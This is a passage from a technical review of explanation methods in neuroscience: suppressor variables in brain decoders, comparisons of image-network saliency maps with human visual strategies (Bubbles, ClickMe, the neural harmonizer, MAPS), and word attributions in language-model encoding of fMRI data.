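Requiring a statistical association also has a drawback, because some features are informative only in combination. Martin and Haufe (2026) illustrate this in *cc-Shapley* with a target that is the product of two features. If each feature is 1 or −1 at random, neither alone helps predict the product, but together they determine it. A strict test that checks each feature alone would reject both. This could easily happen in a brain where the informative signal is whether the activity of two regions rises and falls together, regardless of what each does separately.

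### Repairs

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends activation patterns to deep networks with a method called PatternLocal. The method first fits a linear model to the network's behaviour around one input, as LIME does. It then computes the covariance of each feature with the linear model's output across the training examples, giving more weight to those close to that input.

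They illustrate the method with three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where the class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best classifier uses (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), and x₃ is a suppressor. At the point (0, 1, 0), the gradient of this product is (1, 0, −1), so x₁ and x₃ get scores of equal size. PatternLocal is supposed to give x₃ a score of zero.

The published proof of this uses covariances from the whole dataset, but the method uses covariances from the neighbourhood of the input, and this changes the scores. If all the variances are 1 and the weighting is a Gaussian with a width of 1, the scores at this point are in the ratio 5 : 1 : −2. The suppressor's score is smaller than in the gradient but not zero. A wider neighbourhood brings it closer to zero but makes the explanation less local.

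The main test used 40,000 images of simple block shapes hidden in noise. When the class depended on a combination of two shapes, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods. It also stayed stable as the noise became more correlated, while the others got worse. When the shapes could move and turn in correlated noise, PatternLocal did no better than simple edge filters and sometimes did worse. An edge filter doesn't use the network, so a good score on that task is weak evidence that a method explains the network.

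Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned each method's settings against the known answers. This is fair for a benchmark, but nobody knows the answers for a real brain recording, and PatternLocal had more settings to tune than most of the other methods.

On brain scans with artificial lesions, PatternLocal's maps had an average error of 0.166, compared with 0.101 for integrated gradients. When the researchers kept only scores above 0.9, PatternLocal did better, with an error of 0.102 against 0.166. Even then, 83% of the importance in PatternLocal's maps lay outside the lesions, compared with 54% for integrated gradients, whose results varied greatly from scan to scan. PatternLocal also needs many similar training examples in which the same position means the same thing, a condition that aligned brain scans meet better than ordinary photographs.

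Martin and Haufe's own solution uses knowledge of causes. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test, and blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. One would expect a reading of 133 from either a healthy person who ate 120 grams or a diabetic who ate 20. Eating more therefore makes diabetes less likely at a given reading, and ordinary Shapley values make a big breakfast look protective. Martin and Haufe instead calculate how much one could learn about diabetes from breakfast if someone set the glucose level by hand. One could learn nothing, so breakfast scores 0. The calculation requires a diagram of what causes what, which researchers rarely have for hundreds of electrodes or voxels.

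A simpler approach is whitening, which removes the correlations between inputs before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines whether this reduces the influence of suppressors. In the two-sensor example, the form of whitening that changes the sensors least turns the weights from 1 and −1 into 2 and −1, up to scale. This halves the suppressor's relative weight but doesn't remove it, because each whitened input mixes both sensors.

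Researchers can also change the decoder itself. *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks and Adversarial Robustness* (McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues, 2023) reports on models trained to tell from fMRI which task a person was doing. Many of the models were about equally accurate, but their saliency maps varied widely in quality. Training with small input changes chosen to mislead the model improved the maps without hurting accuracy. The maps may have improved partly because the models relied less on suppressors. An adversary that can shift every sensor by 0.1 can shift the output of a decoder with weights of 1 and −1 by 0.2, but the output of one that uses only sensor 1 by only 0.1, so this kind of training discourages cancellation.

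McClure and colleagues judged a map by how closely it matched the places where brain activity differed between tasks. Their results are therefore good evidence that the maps came to match the brain data better, but not that they became more faithful to the models.

As an alternative, Wilming's team suggests keeping only the features that both a model-based and a data-based map select. In the example, this leaves sensor 1. However, this method would wrongly discard features that are informative only in combination. Printing both maps side by side avoids this.

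### Reading a decoder's map of the brain

What a bright or dark spot on a decoder's map supports depends on how the researchers computed the map:

| Result at one location | What it supports | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| High attribution that has passed a deletion test | The decoder's output depends on this recording | That the recording contains the signal |
| Low attribution | The decoder makes little use of this recording | That the signal is absent |
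| Strong activation pattern | The recording varies with the decoder's output | That the brain uses this activity, or that it comes from the tissue under the sensor |
| Activation pattern near zero | The recording has little linear relation to the output | That it is uninformative in combination with others |

None of these results rules out a signal from outside the brain. If people move their eyes differently for faces and houses, the electrodes near the eyes carry information about the picture. The decoder may use this information, and then both the attribution and the activation pattern will be high at those electrodes.

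Training a new decoder on the highlighted location or period alone is a useful extra check. For example, the arm-movement decoder of Fraternali and colleagues relied mostly on the preparation period before the movement. The brain may already have been planning the direction then, or the decoder may have used the period as a baseline to subtract from later activity. If a decoder trained only on the preparation period predicts the direction better than chance, the period contains information about the direction. If that decoder fails, the period might still be informative when combined with activity during the movement.

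Haufe's neuroimaging paper discusses where a surgeon can cut without damaging a brain function. Relying on decoder weights is dangerous, since they can be large for tissue that has nothing to do with the function and small for tissue that does. Activation patterns are better, but they aren't enough for this decision, because a region may carry a copy of a signal that the function doesn't need, and its activation pattern would look just as strong as an essential region's.

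## Comparing model explanations with human visual strategies

Researchers who study image classifiers often compare a network's heat map with the parts of the picture that people use. If both highlight a dog's face, that does not by itself show that the network recognises dogs the way people do. Researchers cannot compute a gradient for a person, so the human map has to come from an experiment, and different experiments measure different things.

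### Bubbles and ClickMe

*Bubbles* (Gosselin and Schyns, 2001) introduced a way to find out which parts of a picture help people recognise it. Participants categorise the picture while viewing it through a grey mask with randomly placed holes. A region's score is the share of correct answers among the trials in which it was visible. If someone is right 75% of the time overall, a region that makes no difference scores about 0.75. A region visible in 200 trials, 180 of them correct, scores 0.90.

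*Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information* (Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin, 2001) applied the method to 45 students, who all saw the same ten faces but each did one of three tasks. The experimenters adjusted the number of holes to keep accuracy at 75%. Students needed 33 holes on average to identify a face, 20 to tell whether it was male or female, and 15 to tell whether it had an expression. In the finest detail, they relied on the eyes, mouth and chin for identity, one eye for gender, and the mouth for expression, so a human map depends on the task as well as the picture.

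Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, objected that the holes can change the strategy they are supposed to reveal, because people use whatever happens to be visible. They found this effect in one task. Gosselin and Schyns defended the method with two experiments on faces. In one, people seemed to use roughly similar strategies whether the pictures had holes or added noise. In the other, the contrast energy people needed to identify a face fell linearly as the number of holes rose, which Gosselin and Schyns took as a sign that the strategy stayed the same. But Murray and Gold (2004), in *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns*, point out that the contrast experiment used 400 to 700 tiny holes, while earlier experiments had used about 25 larger ones. They rightly add that finding no problem in one task doesn't rule it out in others.

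Their mathematical point matters more for comparisons with networks, because even a perfect model of a person can have a saliency map that disagrees with the person's Bubbles map. Suppose a person tells two pictures apart by adding up weighted pixels, with some random error. Apart from blurring and a constant, the Bubbles map is then each pixel's weight times the difference between the two pictures at that pixel. Adding random noise to the pictures, as in the spike-triggered average, recovers only the weights. For example, if two pixels each have a weight of 2, and the pictures differ by 3 at the first pixel and 0 at the second, Bubbles gives 6 and 0, while the noise method gives 2 and 2. A Bubbles map is thus closer to an attribution than to a saliency map.

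Bubbles also takes thousands of trials to map a few dozen pictures. Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning what and where to attend*, collected far more maps with an online game called ClickMe. Players see a photograph with its category written above it and paint over the parts most informative for recognising the object. A network receives only the painted parts and classifies the object from them. The round ends when the network classifies the object correctly or after seven seconds, and players earn more points for faster rounds. The game attracted 1,235 players, who made 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs. A pixel's score is the share of players who painted it.

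ClickMe records what players believe is informative, whereas Bubbles records what actually helped, so Linsley and colleagues checked the players' beliefs against performance. They gave 120 people about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture contained an animal. Accuracy reached its ceiling when 40% of the features marked in ClickMe were visible, which was 6% of the pixels. With maps of what catches people's attention when they have no task, accuracy did not reach its ceiling until the whole picture was visible. The marked parts are therefore enough for quick recognition, but people may also use other parts when they can see them.

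### Saliency maps of 84 networks

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared ClickMe maps with the saliency maps of 84 networks. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only how two maps rank the pixels. For example, if people rank four regions A, B, C, D and a network ranks them B, A, C, D, the ranks differ by 1, 1, 0 and 0. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 2/(4 × 15) = 0.8.

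People don't agree perfectly with each other either. When Fel and colleagues split the players into two random halves, the maps from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.66. They divided each network's correlation by this number, so a network that scored 100% would agree with people as well as the two halves agree with each other. The highest-scoring network, DenseNet121, reached 38%, a raw correlation of about 0.25.

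Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement with people fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate, ConvNeXt, correctly classified 85.8% of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, but its agreement score was 22%. BagNet33 had the same agreement score with an accuracy of only 63%. The comparison covers networks available in 2022, and the trend may not hold for later ones.

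Players tend to paint the middle of a picture, so Fel and colleagues also scored the average of all ClickMe maps as a fixed baseline for every picture. Only 42 of the 84 networks beat it. A method that produces blurry, central maps can therefore get a respectable score without showing anything about the network.

### The neural harmonizer

Fel and colleagues then trained networks to agree with people. Their neural harmonizer adds the mismatch between the two maps to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

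loss = classification error + λ₁ × Σ ‖human map − saliency map‖ + λ₂ × Σ weight²

The first sum runs over several versions of the maps, from sharp to blurred. The distance between two maps, ‖ ‖, is the square root of the summed squared differences. The coefficient λ₁ sets how much the mismatch counts, and the last term discourages large weights. Before comparing two maps, the harmonizer rescales each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then sets negative values to 0. This prevents the network from reducing the mismatch just by shrinking its gradients.

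Comparing blurred versions of the maps reduces the penalty when the network highlights a pixel near the one people marked. Suppose a picture has four pixels, and people mark only the fourth, while the network's gradient is nonzero only at the third. After rescaling, the highlighted pixel has a value of 1.73 in each map, so the sharp maps are √(1.73² + 1.73²) = 2.45 apart. Averaging the pixels in pairs makes the two maps identical at that scale. If the network had highlighted the first pixel instead, the averaged maps would be 1.41 apart.

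A harmonized vision transformer scored 72.6% for agreement with people on photographs it had not seen in training, up from 28.7%, and its accuracy improved by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet50 showed similar gains. EfficientNetB0's agreement with people also improved greatly, but its accuracy hardly changed.

### A new strategy or only new gradients

Once a human-like map is a training target, a human-like map mostly shows that the training worked. The network may have changed what it uses to recognise objects, or only its gradients. An artificial example shows how far apart these can be. Pixels in a digital photograph usually have 256 possible brightness levels, in steps of 1/255. Let x₁ be a pixel on the object and x₂ a pixel in the background, and let

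f = x₂ + 0.003 × sin(2π × 255 × x₁)

The sine is zero at every possible brightness level, so the output is always x₂ and depends only on the background. Yet the gradient is 4.8 for the object pixel and 1 for the background pixel, so the saliency map looks human-like. Training is unlikely to produce a function this contrived, but the example shows that evidence for a new strategy has to come from something other than the gradients.

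In one such test, Fel and colleagues asked 199 people whether pictures contained an animal, revealing between 1% and 100% of the features that players had marked in an earlier two-person game. They gave the networks the same task and compared how accuracy rose as more features became visible. The harmonized networks, especially the transformer, followed the human curve unusually closely for their accuracy, although they had not been trained to match these decisions. The function f would fail this test because it gets no information from the object, so harmonization probably changed more than the gradients. However, the test is not fully independent, because the revealed features came from the same kind of human map as the training target.

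*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) provides separate evidence from neural recordings at 95 sites in the inferotemporal (IT) cortex of two macaques. IT cortex is a late stage of the visual system that is important for recognising objects. The original experimenters had shifted each picture so that every part of it fell on the neurons' receptive fields in turn. Linsley's team fitted a regression to predict the neurons' responses from each network's internal activity and tested it on new pictures.

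Among 135 ordinary networks, those that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to predict the neurons less well. Six harmonized networks did significantly better on average than the best of the 135 in all three sets of recordings. These predictions use the activity inside a network, not its gradients, so harmonizing must have changed the networks' features.

But the neurons came from areas that respond strongly to faces, and ClickMe players nearly always marked the faces of animals. Harmonizing may simply have made the networks more sensitive to faces, which would help with these neurons in particular. Linsley and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of neurons could bias the results, but report that ordinary networks show the same trade-off on three datasets from other IT neurons. This supports the trade-off, but to show that the harmonizer's advantage is general, they would also have to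 test harmonized networks on those neurons. Even the harmonized networks explained only 50–60% of the variance.

Human maps can also make a network more robust, though the clearest example uses a different training method from the harmonizer. In *Human-Aided Saliency Maps Improve Generalization of Deep Learning* (2021), the researchers built the human maps into the training pictures. In a contest to detect faked irises, including a type of fake missing from the training data, this lowered the error rate from 48% to 16% with the same 765 pictures. The harmonizer leaves the pictures intact, so the network can still use any misleading shortcuts in them.

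Two 2026 studies of attention maps gave more reason for caution. In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) retrained only the attention weights of a vision transformer, using maps of where people look. Its attention maps became more human-like on all five measures, and more so than those of a control trained on human maps paired with the wrong pictures. The network also switched from slightly favouring large objects to slightly favouring small ones, as people do. Its accuracy stayed the same on ordinary photographs, distorted photographs and a set unlike its training data.

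Knights presents this as human-like attention with no loss of accuracy. But accuracy would also be expected to stay the same if the attention maps had moved without affecting how the network makes its decisions. Comparing the network's errors picture by picture before and after training would help distinguish these explanations. The procedure also doesn't work for every network. On a ResNet-50, with Grad-CAM in place of attention, it made the maps less human-like and cut accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7%.

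In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) found that the attention maps closest to human gaze were not human-like in other ways. They trained four networks to caption pictures and recorded the gaze of 49 people, who either described a scene or said what someone in it was paying attention to. Two people's gaze maps had a correlation of only about 0.26. Maps from networks that wrote captions with an LSTM reached 81–89% of the agreement between two people, compared with 47–74% for those that used a transformer. But the LSTM networks' attention was spread widely and changed little between the two tasks, with a correlation of about 0.75 between their maps for each task, compared with 0.66 for people.

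The study also found that agreement with human gaze depended mainly on the part of the network that generates the caption, whereas prediction of fMRI responses depended more on the part that processes the image. A network's agreement with gaze is therefore a poor guide to how well it predicts brain activity.

### Why recognizability is a poor criterion

Masked Attribution-based Probing of Strategies (*MAPS*; Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues, 2025) compares behaviour instead of attribution maps. It hides all but the top-ranked pixels of each picture, then checks whether pictures that were easy to recognise in full are still easy and hard ones are still hard.

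One might expect a good explanation to be a set of pixels from which people can still recognise the object. The trouble with this criterion is that a mask can make a picture easier for reasons unrelated to how people see the full picture. Suppose people recognise four pictures with the following accuracies:

| Picture | Full picture | Mask A | Mask B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
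| 3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.7 |

Mask A gives the higher accuracy, but its correlation with the full pictures is 0. Mask B makes every picture slightly harder and has a correlation of 1, so it preserves whatever makes some pictures harder than others. Muzellec and colleagues call this correlation "consistency".

Real masks showed a similar pattern. In the task, people saw a picture for 100 milliseconds and then chose which of two objects it had shown. When the researchers removed everything but the object, accuracy was 0.93 but consistency was only 0.38. With masks based on Bubbles, accuracy was 0.83 and consistency was 0.56. Background clutter may be part of what makes a picture hard, and cutting out the object removes it. Near-perfect accuracy also leaves less variation to correlate, although the researchers report reliability above 0.8 for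 every dataset.

### Testing MAPS on pairs of networks

To find out which explanations make good masks, Muzellec and colleagues applied 12 attribution methods to 11 networks. They also trained networks repeatedly from different random starting points. Maps from different methods for the same network differed far more than maps from the same method for independently trained copies. This is unsurprising, since some methods measure sensitivity and others measure contribution. A comparison with people can therefore depend more on the choice of method than on the details of training.

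They then tested MAPS on pairs of networks, where they could compute both maps and therefore knew how similar the explanations were:

1. For each target network, they chose the reference network that found the same pictures easy or hard. For ResNet-50, this was VGG19.
2. For each attribution method, they computed maps for both networks and measured the distance between them.
3. They masked pictures using only the reference network's maps and showed them to both networks.
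4. They correlated the two networks' accuracies across the masked pictures, and checked whether methods that gave more similar maps also gave more similar behaviour.

For most targets they did. With ResNet-50 as the target, the correlation between the two kinds of similarity was 0.70. This figure is somewhat optimistic because it is the highest correlation among several cut-offs for how many pixels to keep.

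A more basic limit is that the test's "known answer" is how similar two networks' maps are, not whether either map is faithful. A method that traced the edges of every object, whatever the network had learned, would produce nearly identical maps for both networks. If the masked pictures then affected both networks in the same way, the method would do well. MAPS therefore needs a randomization test alongside it.

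Noise Tunnel Saliency, which works like SmoothGrad, was the best method, with an average correlation in behaviour of 0.73. Deconvolution was the worst, but its average was only modestly lower, at 0.66.

### People and macaques

Muzellec and colleagues next tested 56 people on 40 new pictures, masked according to Noise Tunnel maps from ConvNeXt, the network whose behaviour best matched people's. Accuracy was still 0.84 when only 5% of the pixels were visible, and consistency never fell below 0.40. Accuracy was significantly higher than with Bubbles masks. Consistency was also higher, but not significantly (p = 0.07). Merely matching Bubbles would be useful, because the Bubbles maps for these pictures had taken about 36,000 human trials, while the network's maps required none.

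The paper also compares ConvNeXt's behaviour on masked pictures with people's behaviour on full ones. The match was about as good as with Bubbles, and the paper reports that it was significantly better for Noise Tunnel than for Deconvolution (p = 0.009). However, the reported test statistic, 1.888 with five degrees of freedom, corresponds to a one-sided p of about 0.06, so this part of the evidence for Noise Tunnel is weak.

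The macaque tests used the same design. Two monkeys did the task with full pictures, and a self-supervised version of ResNet-50 was given the masked ones. The network's accuracies matched the monkeys' better with Noise Tunnel masks than with Deconvolution masks (p = 0.019). The same was true when the researchers replaced the monkeys' choices with the output of a decoder trained on the monkeys' IT neurons (p = 0.017).

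Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the explanations capture strategies shared across species, but only the network saw masked pictures in these comparisons. If a network already behaves like a monkey on full pictures, any mask that preserves the network's behaviour will tend to preserve the resemblance, whichever pixels the monkey uses. Noise Tunnel masks preserved networks' ordinary behaviour better than Deconvolution masks did. The experiment in which people saw the masked pictures is better evidence about biological vision, and the natural next step would be to repeat it with monkeys.

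### Separating the model from the method

Comparing a network's map with a human map tests two assumptions together, that the network uses the same parts of the picture as people do and that the method correctly shows which parts the network uses. The maps could differ because either assumption is wrong, and they can still agree when both are wrong. For example, if a network recognises ships by the surrounding water, but the method always highlights the middle of the picture, where the ship is, the network's map would resemble a human one.

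The 2022 trade-off between accuracy and agreement is ambiguous in the same way. The more accurate networks may have used less human-like information, or their gradients may have been a worse guide to what they used. MAPS offers some support for the second explanation. Among its 11 networks, the more accurate ones matched people more closely in which pictures were hard for them, with a correlation of 0.90. But MAPS tested far fewer networks than the 2022 work, and on only ten kinds of object.

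Comparing scores is even harder when the method changes along with the model. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) still uses agreement with ClickMe as a benchmark, but some of its calculations start from a compressed code instead of pixels, then use a decoder to convert the saliency back to pixels. A difference in score could then come from the model or from the conversion.

Researchers can test an explanation method without involving people, using deletion tests and planted signals on the network they are studying. They should choose the method before looking at any human maps, because choosing the one that agrees best with people favors explanations that look plausible over those that are faithful to the network.

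Researchers can test the model by keeping the explanation method fixed and comparing networks whose strategies are known to differ. For example, they could train one copy of a network on photographs whose backgrounds give away the category, and another on photographs whose backgrounds don't. If both copies agree equally well with human maps, the agreement score is of little use for networks whose strategies are unknown. The harmonizer also needs a control like the one Knights used, in which a network is trained on human maps paired with the wrong pictures.

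Another option is to train networks without using human maps as targets. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, links human-like explanations to robustness in networks whose output can never change faster than their input. These networks don't need human maps during training, so any agreement with people is more informative.

The most direct way to compare people and networks is to measure both with the same method. Bubbles works on both because it needs only pictures and answers, not gradients. In 2001, Bonnar and colleagues used it to test both students and a simple program that compared the visible parts of a face with stored pictures. The program's maps agreed only partly with those of the students, who did not always use the parts that differed most between the categories. Since both sets of maps came from the same procedure, a separate explanation method can't account for the difference.

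Even a perfect match between human and model importance maps would show only that both rely on the same parts of an image. A person and a network might both rely on a zebra's flank, the person for its shape and the network for its stripes. Testing both on an image of a horse with a zebra's stripes would help to distinguish these strategies.

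## Which words drive predictions of brain activity

Explanation methods can score the words of a text in the same way they score the regions of a picture. To study language, neuroscientists often record people's brain activity while they read or listen to a story. They then give the same text to a large language model, a network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and use the model's internal activity to predict the recordings. Researchers disagree about why these predictions work better than chance, and one way to investigate is to trace the predictions back to individual words.

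### From a story to a voxel

Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2025), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment Through Input Attribution*, used fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter book. The chapter's 5,176 words appeared one at a time for half a second each. The scanner took a reading every two seconds, so each scan covers four words. The team turned a language model into an encoding model in four steps:

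1. For each word, give the model the 640-word passage that ends with it, and record one layer's activity at that word. In their five main models, this is a list of 2,048 numbers.
2. Average the lists for the four words in a scan.
3. Join the averages from the previous four scans, because blood flow takes several seconds to respond. This makes 8,192 numbers.
4. Fit a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to predict each voxel from these numbers.

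Brain alignment is the correlation between predicted and measured activity in parts of the recording not used to fit the regression. This method is standard, and *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) describes nearly the same one for seven people listening to stories, with nine stories for fitting and another for testing.

Applying the chain rule through the regression and the language model gives the gradient of a voxel's predicted response with respect to each word. Suppose a scan covers two words with inputs a and b, and the layer has a single unit. The unit's activity is a at the first word and b + 0.5a at the second, because the model carries over half of the first input. The average activity is 0.75a + 0.5b. If the regression weight is 4, the predicted response is 3a + 2b, so the gradient is 3 for the first word and 2 for the second. The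 first word has the larger gradient because it affects the unit's activity at both words.

In a real model, each word enters as a list of numbers, and the word's score is the sum of the scores of those numbers. The first version of the study mainly used gradient times input, while the 2026 revision mainly uses integrated gradients, with a baseline of zeros that doesn't correspond to any word.

### Brain prediction and next-word prediction

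Schrimpf and colleagues argued in 2021 that the success of next-word models at predicting brain activity is evidence that the brain also relies on prediction to understand language. Proietti and colleagues tested whether predicting brain activity depends on the same words as predicting the next word. Their five main models, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters, were three transformers, a state-space model (which keeps a running summary of the text) and a hybrid of the two types. For each scan, the researchers scored how important each word was for predicting brain activity and for predicting the next word of the story.

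They defined the most important words as the smallest group whose scores add up to a chosen share of the total. The overlap between two groups is the number of words in both divided by the number in either. For example, two groups of ten words that share three have an overlap of 3/17, or 0.18. For groups covering up to 10% of the total score, the overlap between the two tasks was between 0.1 and 0.2, compared with almost zero for random groups. The important words therefore overlapped more than they would by chance, but most differed between the tasks.

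Next-word prediction relied most on the last few words, with a smaller peak at the start of the passage. Brain prediction had a broader peak over recent words and usually a much weaker one at the start. When the team shortened the passages to 80 words, brain prediction peaked around 12 words back, while next-word prediction peaked over the last five.

Some of this difference may come from the pipeline. In the two-word example, the voxel depends more on the first word, whereas a model that predicts the next word from the unit's activity at the second word alone, b + 0.5a, depends twice as much on the second word as on the first. The pattern remained when Proietti and colleagues repeated the analysis with one or two scans instead of four. But even a single scan averages four words, while next-word prediction has one target. Scoring the words for four successive next-word predictions together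 would be a fairer comparison.

The two tasks also relied on different types of word. The chapter's words are labelled for meaning, grammar and discourse, which includes characters, emotions and speech. Next-word prediction relied more on grammatical features, while brain prediction drew more evenly on all three types. When the important words were defined as those that together made up 60% of the total score, about 33% of the meaning features fell on words important for brain prediction, compared with about 20% for next-word prediction. Part of this gap arises because the score for brain prediction is spread over more words in the middle and late layers, so more words of every type count as important.

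The results for overlap and position also held in a second dataset, in which nine people read stories from the *Moth Radio Hour*. The word-type analysis did not include this dataset. Merlin and Toneva had already reached a compatible conclusion with a different method in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction* (2022). They scrambled the order of the words, which leaves information about individual words intact, so any change in alignment must come from next-word prediction or something else that depends on order, such as the meaning of phrases.

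Which words are important is less certain than these general patterns. When Proietti and colleagues compared the 640-word and 80-word passages, the important words for next-word prediction overlapped by more than 0.5. For brain prediction, the overlap was below 0.1 for groups covering less than 80% of the score. This may be partly because the shorter passages leave out words that the longer ones include. But even among the last 80 words, the rank correlation was only 0.44 for brain prediction, compared with 0.8 for next-word prediction. The team interprets this as flexible use of context, though unstable scores would produce the same result. Either way, the low overlap between the two tasks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scores for brain prediction hardly match each other across passage lengths.

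The revision also weakened the evidence from the masking test. In the first version, the team replaced the highest-scoring 1% of words with random words from the chapter, and brain alignment fell by nearly 100%. The revision added a control that replaces randomly chosen words, which had little effect on next-word prediction but greatly reduced brain alignment. Replacing the top-scoring words had an equal or larger effect, so the scores contain some information about relative importance, but the drop in the first version was not specific to those words.

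Proietti and colleagues explain the control result by saying that brain alignment depends on coherent text across many words. Another possible explanation is that a regression fitted to intact text performs poorly on the activity that garbled text produces, which is the usual objection to deletion tests.

### Explaining an error instead of a prediction

The scores for brain prediction are not attributions of the predicted activity. They are attributions of the squared error, averaged over all V voxels in a scan:

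E = (1/V) × Σⱼ (yⱼ − ŷⱼ)²

Here yⱼ is the measured activity of voxel j and ŷⱼ is the prediction. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to an input xᵢ is

∂E/∂xᵢ = −(2/V) × Σⱼ (yⱼ − ŷⱼ) × ∂ŷⱼ/∂xᵢ

This is the sum over voxels of each prediction's gradient multiplied by that voxel's residual, yⱼ − ŷⱼ. With a single voxel, every word's gradient is multiplied by the same residual, which can shrink all the scores or reverse their signs but can't change their relative sizes. With many voxels, the residuals determine how much each voxel contributes, and a voxel that the model predicts perfectly contributes nothing.

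Suppose x₁ and x₂ stand for two words and both equal 1. The prediction is x₁ for voxel A and x₂ for voxel B. The measured responses are 1 in A and 3 in B, so the residuals are 0 and 2.

| Score | Word 1 | Word 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the predicted response | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input, for the error | 0 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients, for the error | −0.5 | −2.5 |

Word 1 is the only reason the model predicts voxel A correctly, yet its score under the local gradient of the error is zero. Integrated gradients partly fixes this by using the residuals along the whole path from the baseline. As the inputs rise from 0 to 1, the residual falls from 1 to 0 in voxel A, averaging 0.5, and from 3 to 2 in voxel B, averaging 2.5. Word 1 therefore scores −0.5 for removing voxel A's error, and word 2 scores −2.5. The scores add up to −3, the change in the error from 5 to 2. But word 2's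 score is five times as large as word 1's, although both words contribute equally to the predictions.

Noise in the recording also affects the scores. If the recorded value for voxel B were −1 instead of 3, the integrated gradients score for word 2 would be 1.5 instead of −2.5, even with the same text, model and prediction. A positive score means the word increased the error. If researchers rank words by the absolute value of their scores, a word that made the prediction worse can count as important for brain alignment.

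Integrated gradients of the error therefore show which words moved the predictions towards or away from the measured activity in a particular scan, compared with the baseline. Attributing the predictions themselves would show which words the encoding model uses to make them. Someone studying alignment could reasonably attribute the error, but squared error and alignment are different. For example, predictions that are always 1 too high correlate perfectly with the measurements, yet have a squared error of 1 in every scan.

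The choice of target also makes the comparison between the tasks uneven. For next-word prediction, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct word. Its gradient is −(1/p) × ∂p/∂xᵢ, and the factor −(1/p) is the same for every input. If the model treats the correct word as a single unit, the loss and the probability therefore rank the context words identically by local gradient size. This doesn't hold for the squared error over many voxels, so some of the low overlap could depend on which voxels happened to have large errors.

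Ridge regression probably limits the problem, because it tends to give small weights to voxels it can't predict. Researchers could also attribute the predicted activity of one language region at a time, or leave out unreliable voxels, as *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* does when measuring alignment.

### Predicting the brain from explanations

In *Explanations of Deep Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, Rahimi, Yaghoobzadeh and Daliri (2025) worked in the opposite order. They computed how much each word contributed to a language model's next-word predictions, then used these scores to predict fMRI recordings.

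Russo, Ciarlo and colleagues (2022) had tried this in *Explaining neural activity in human listeners with deep learning*, using an Italian version of the language model GPT-2 and 27 people listening to a 12-minute story. The scores helped explain activity in the left temporal lobe only when the model received longer stretches of the story.

Rahimi's team used three language models and recordings of 147 people listening to stories. They moved a ten-word window along each story, giving each word up to ten scores, one for each position in the window. These scores predicted activity in the auditory cortex better than the model's internal activity did, although the internal activity had 768 numbers per word. The internal activity predicted brain activity better in the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus, two regions involved in combining meanings.

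Auditory cortex responds to sound, so the scores might have tracked how loudly or quickly the narrator spoke. To test this, the team added the scores to a regression that already included 129 acoustic features and the number of words in each scan. The scores still explained some extra variation inside and outside the auditory cortex.

Successful prediction does not show that the attributions are faithful to the language model, because some changes would ruin the scores as explanations without affecting the predictions. The regression learns a separate weight for each score, so it could compensate if the sign of every score were reversed, or if the scores for the first and last positions in the window were swapped.

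In an earlier version of the study, Rahimi and colleagues proposed using brain alignment to judge attribution methods. Gradient times input and the size of the gradient predicted brain activity best, ahead of integrated gradients and erasure. Erasure removes a word and measures how the model's output changes, so its lower brain alignment is little reason to consider it less faithful. In the current version, they no longer treat brain alignment as validation on its own and say researchers must also examine what the scores contain.

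They did this for layer conductance, which measures how much of a word's contribution passes through a given layer. In the last layer, nearly all the conductance belongs to the most recent word, whatever that word is. Each word therefore produces a score of about 1 for the latest position and about 0 for the other nine. Adding up these scores over a scan gives roughly the number of words in the latest position and zero in the others. In every language region the team examined, the last layer's scores still predicted a large share of voxels better than any other layer's did. A voxel that responds more when the narrator speaks faster would produce this result even if its response didn't depend on any word's importance.

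The scores also contain information that a listener doesn't have yet. A word's ten scores include its contribution to predicting words up to nine positions later, but the regression uses them all at the moment the word occurs, before the brain could have computed them. There is a similar problem with the language models themselves. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* points out that accurate predictions of brain activity from a next-word model don't show that the brain predicts the next word.

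### Correlated words, slow blood flow and the linear readout

The effects of words that occur together are hard to separate. If "broom" and "fly" usually appear in the same scenes, a voxel that responds to either one will correlate with both, and the attribution shows only how much the model relied on each word. In a masking test, Proietti and colleagues replaced top-scoring words with others of the same part of speech. Alignment still fell sharply, so broken grammar is probably not the main cause of the drop. But this test cannot separate the effects of "broom" and "fly", which would require a text in which one appears without the other.

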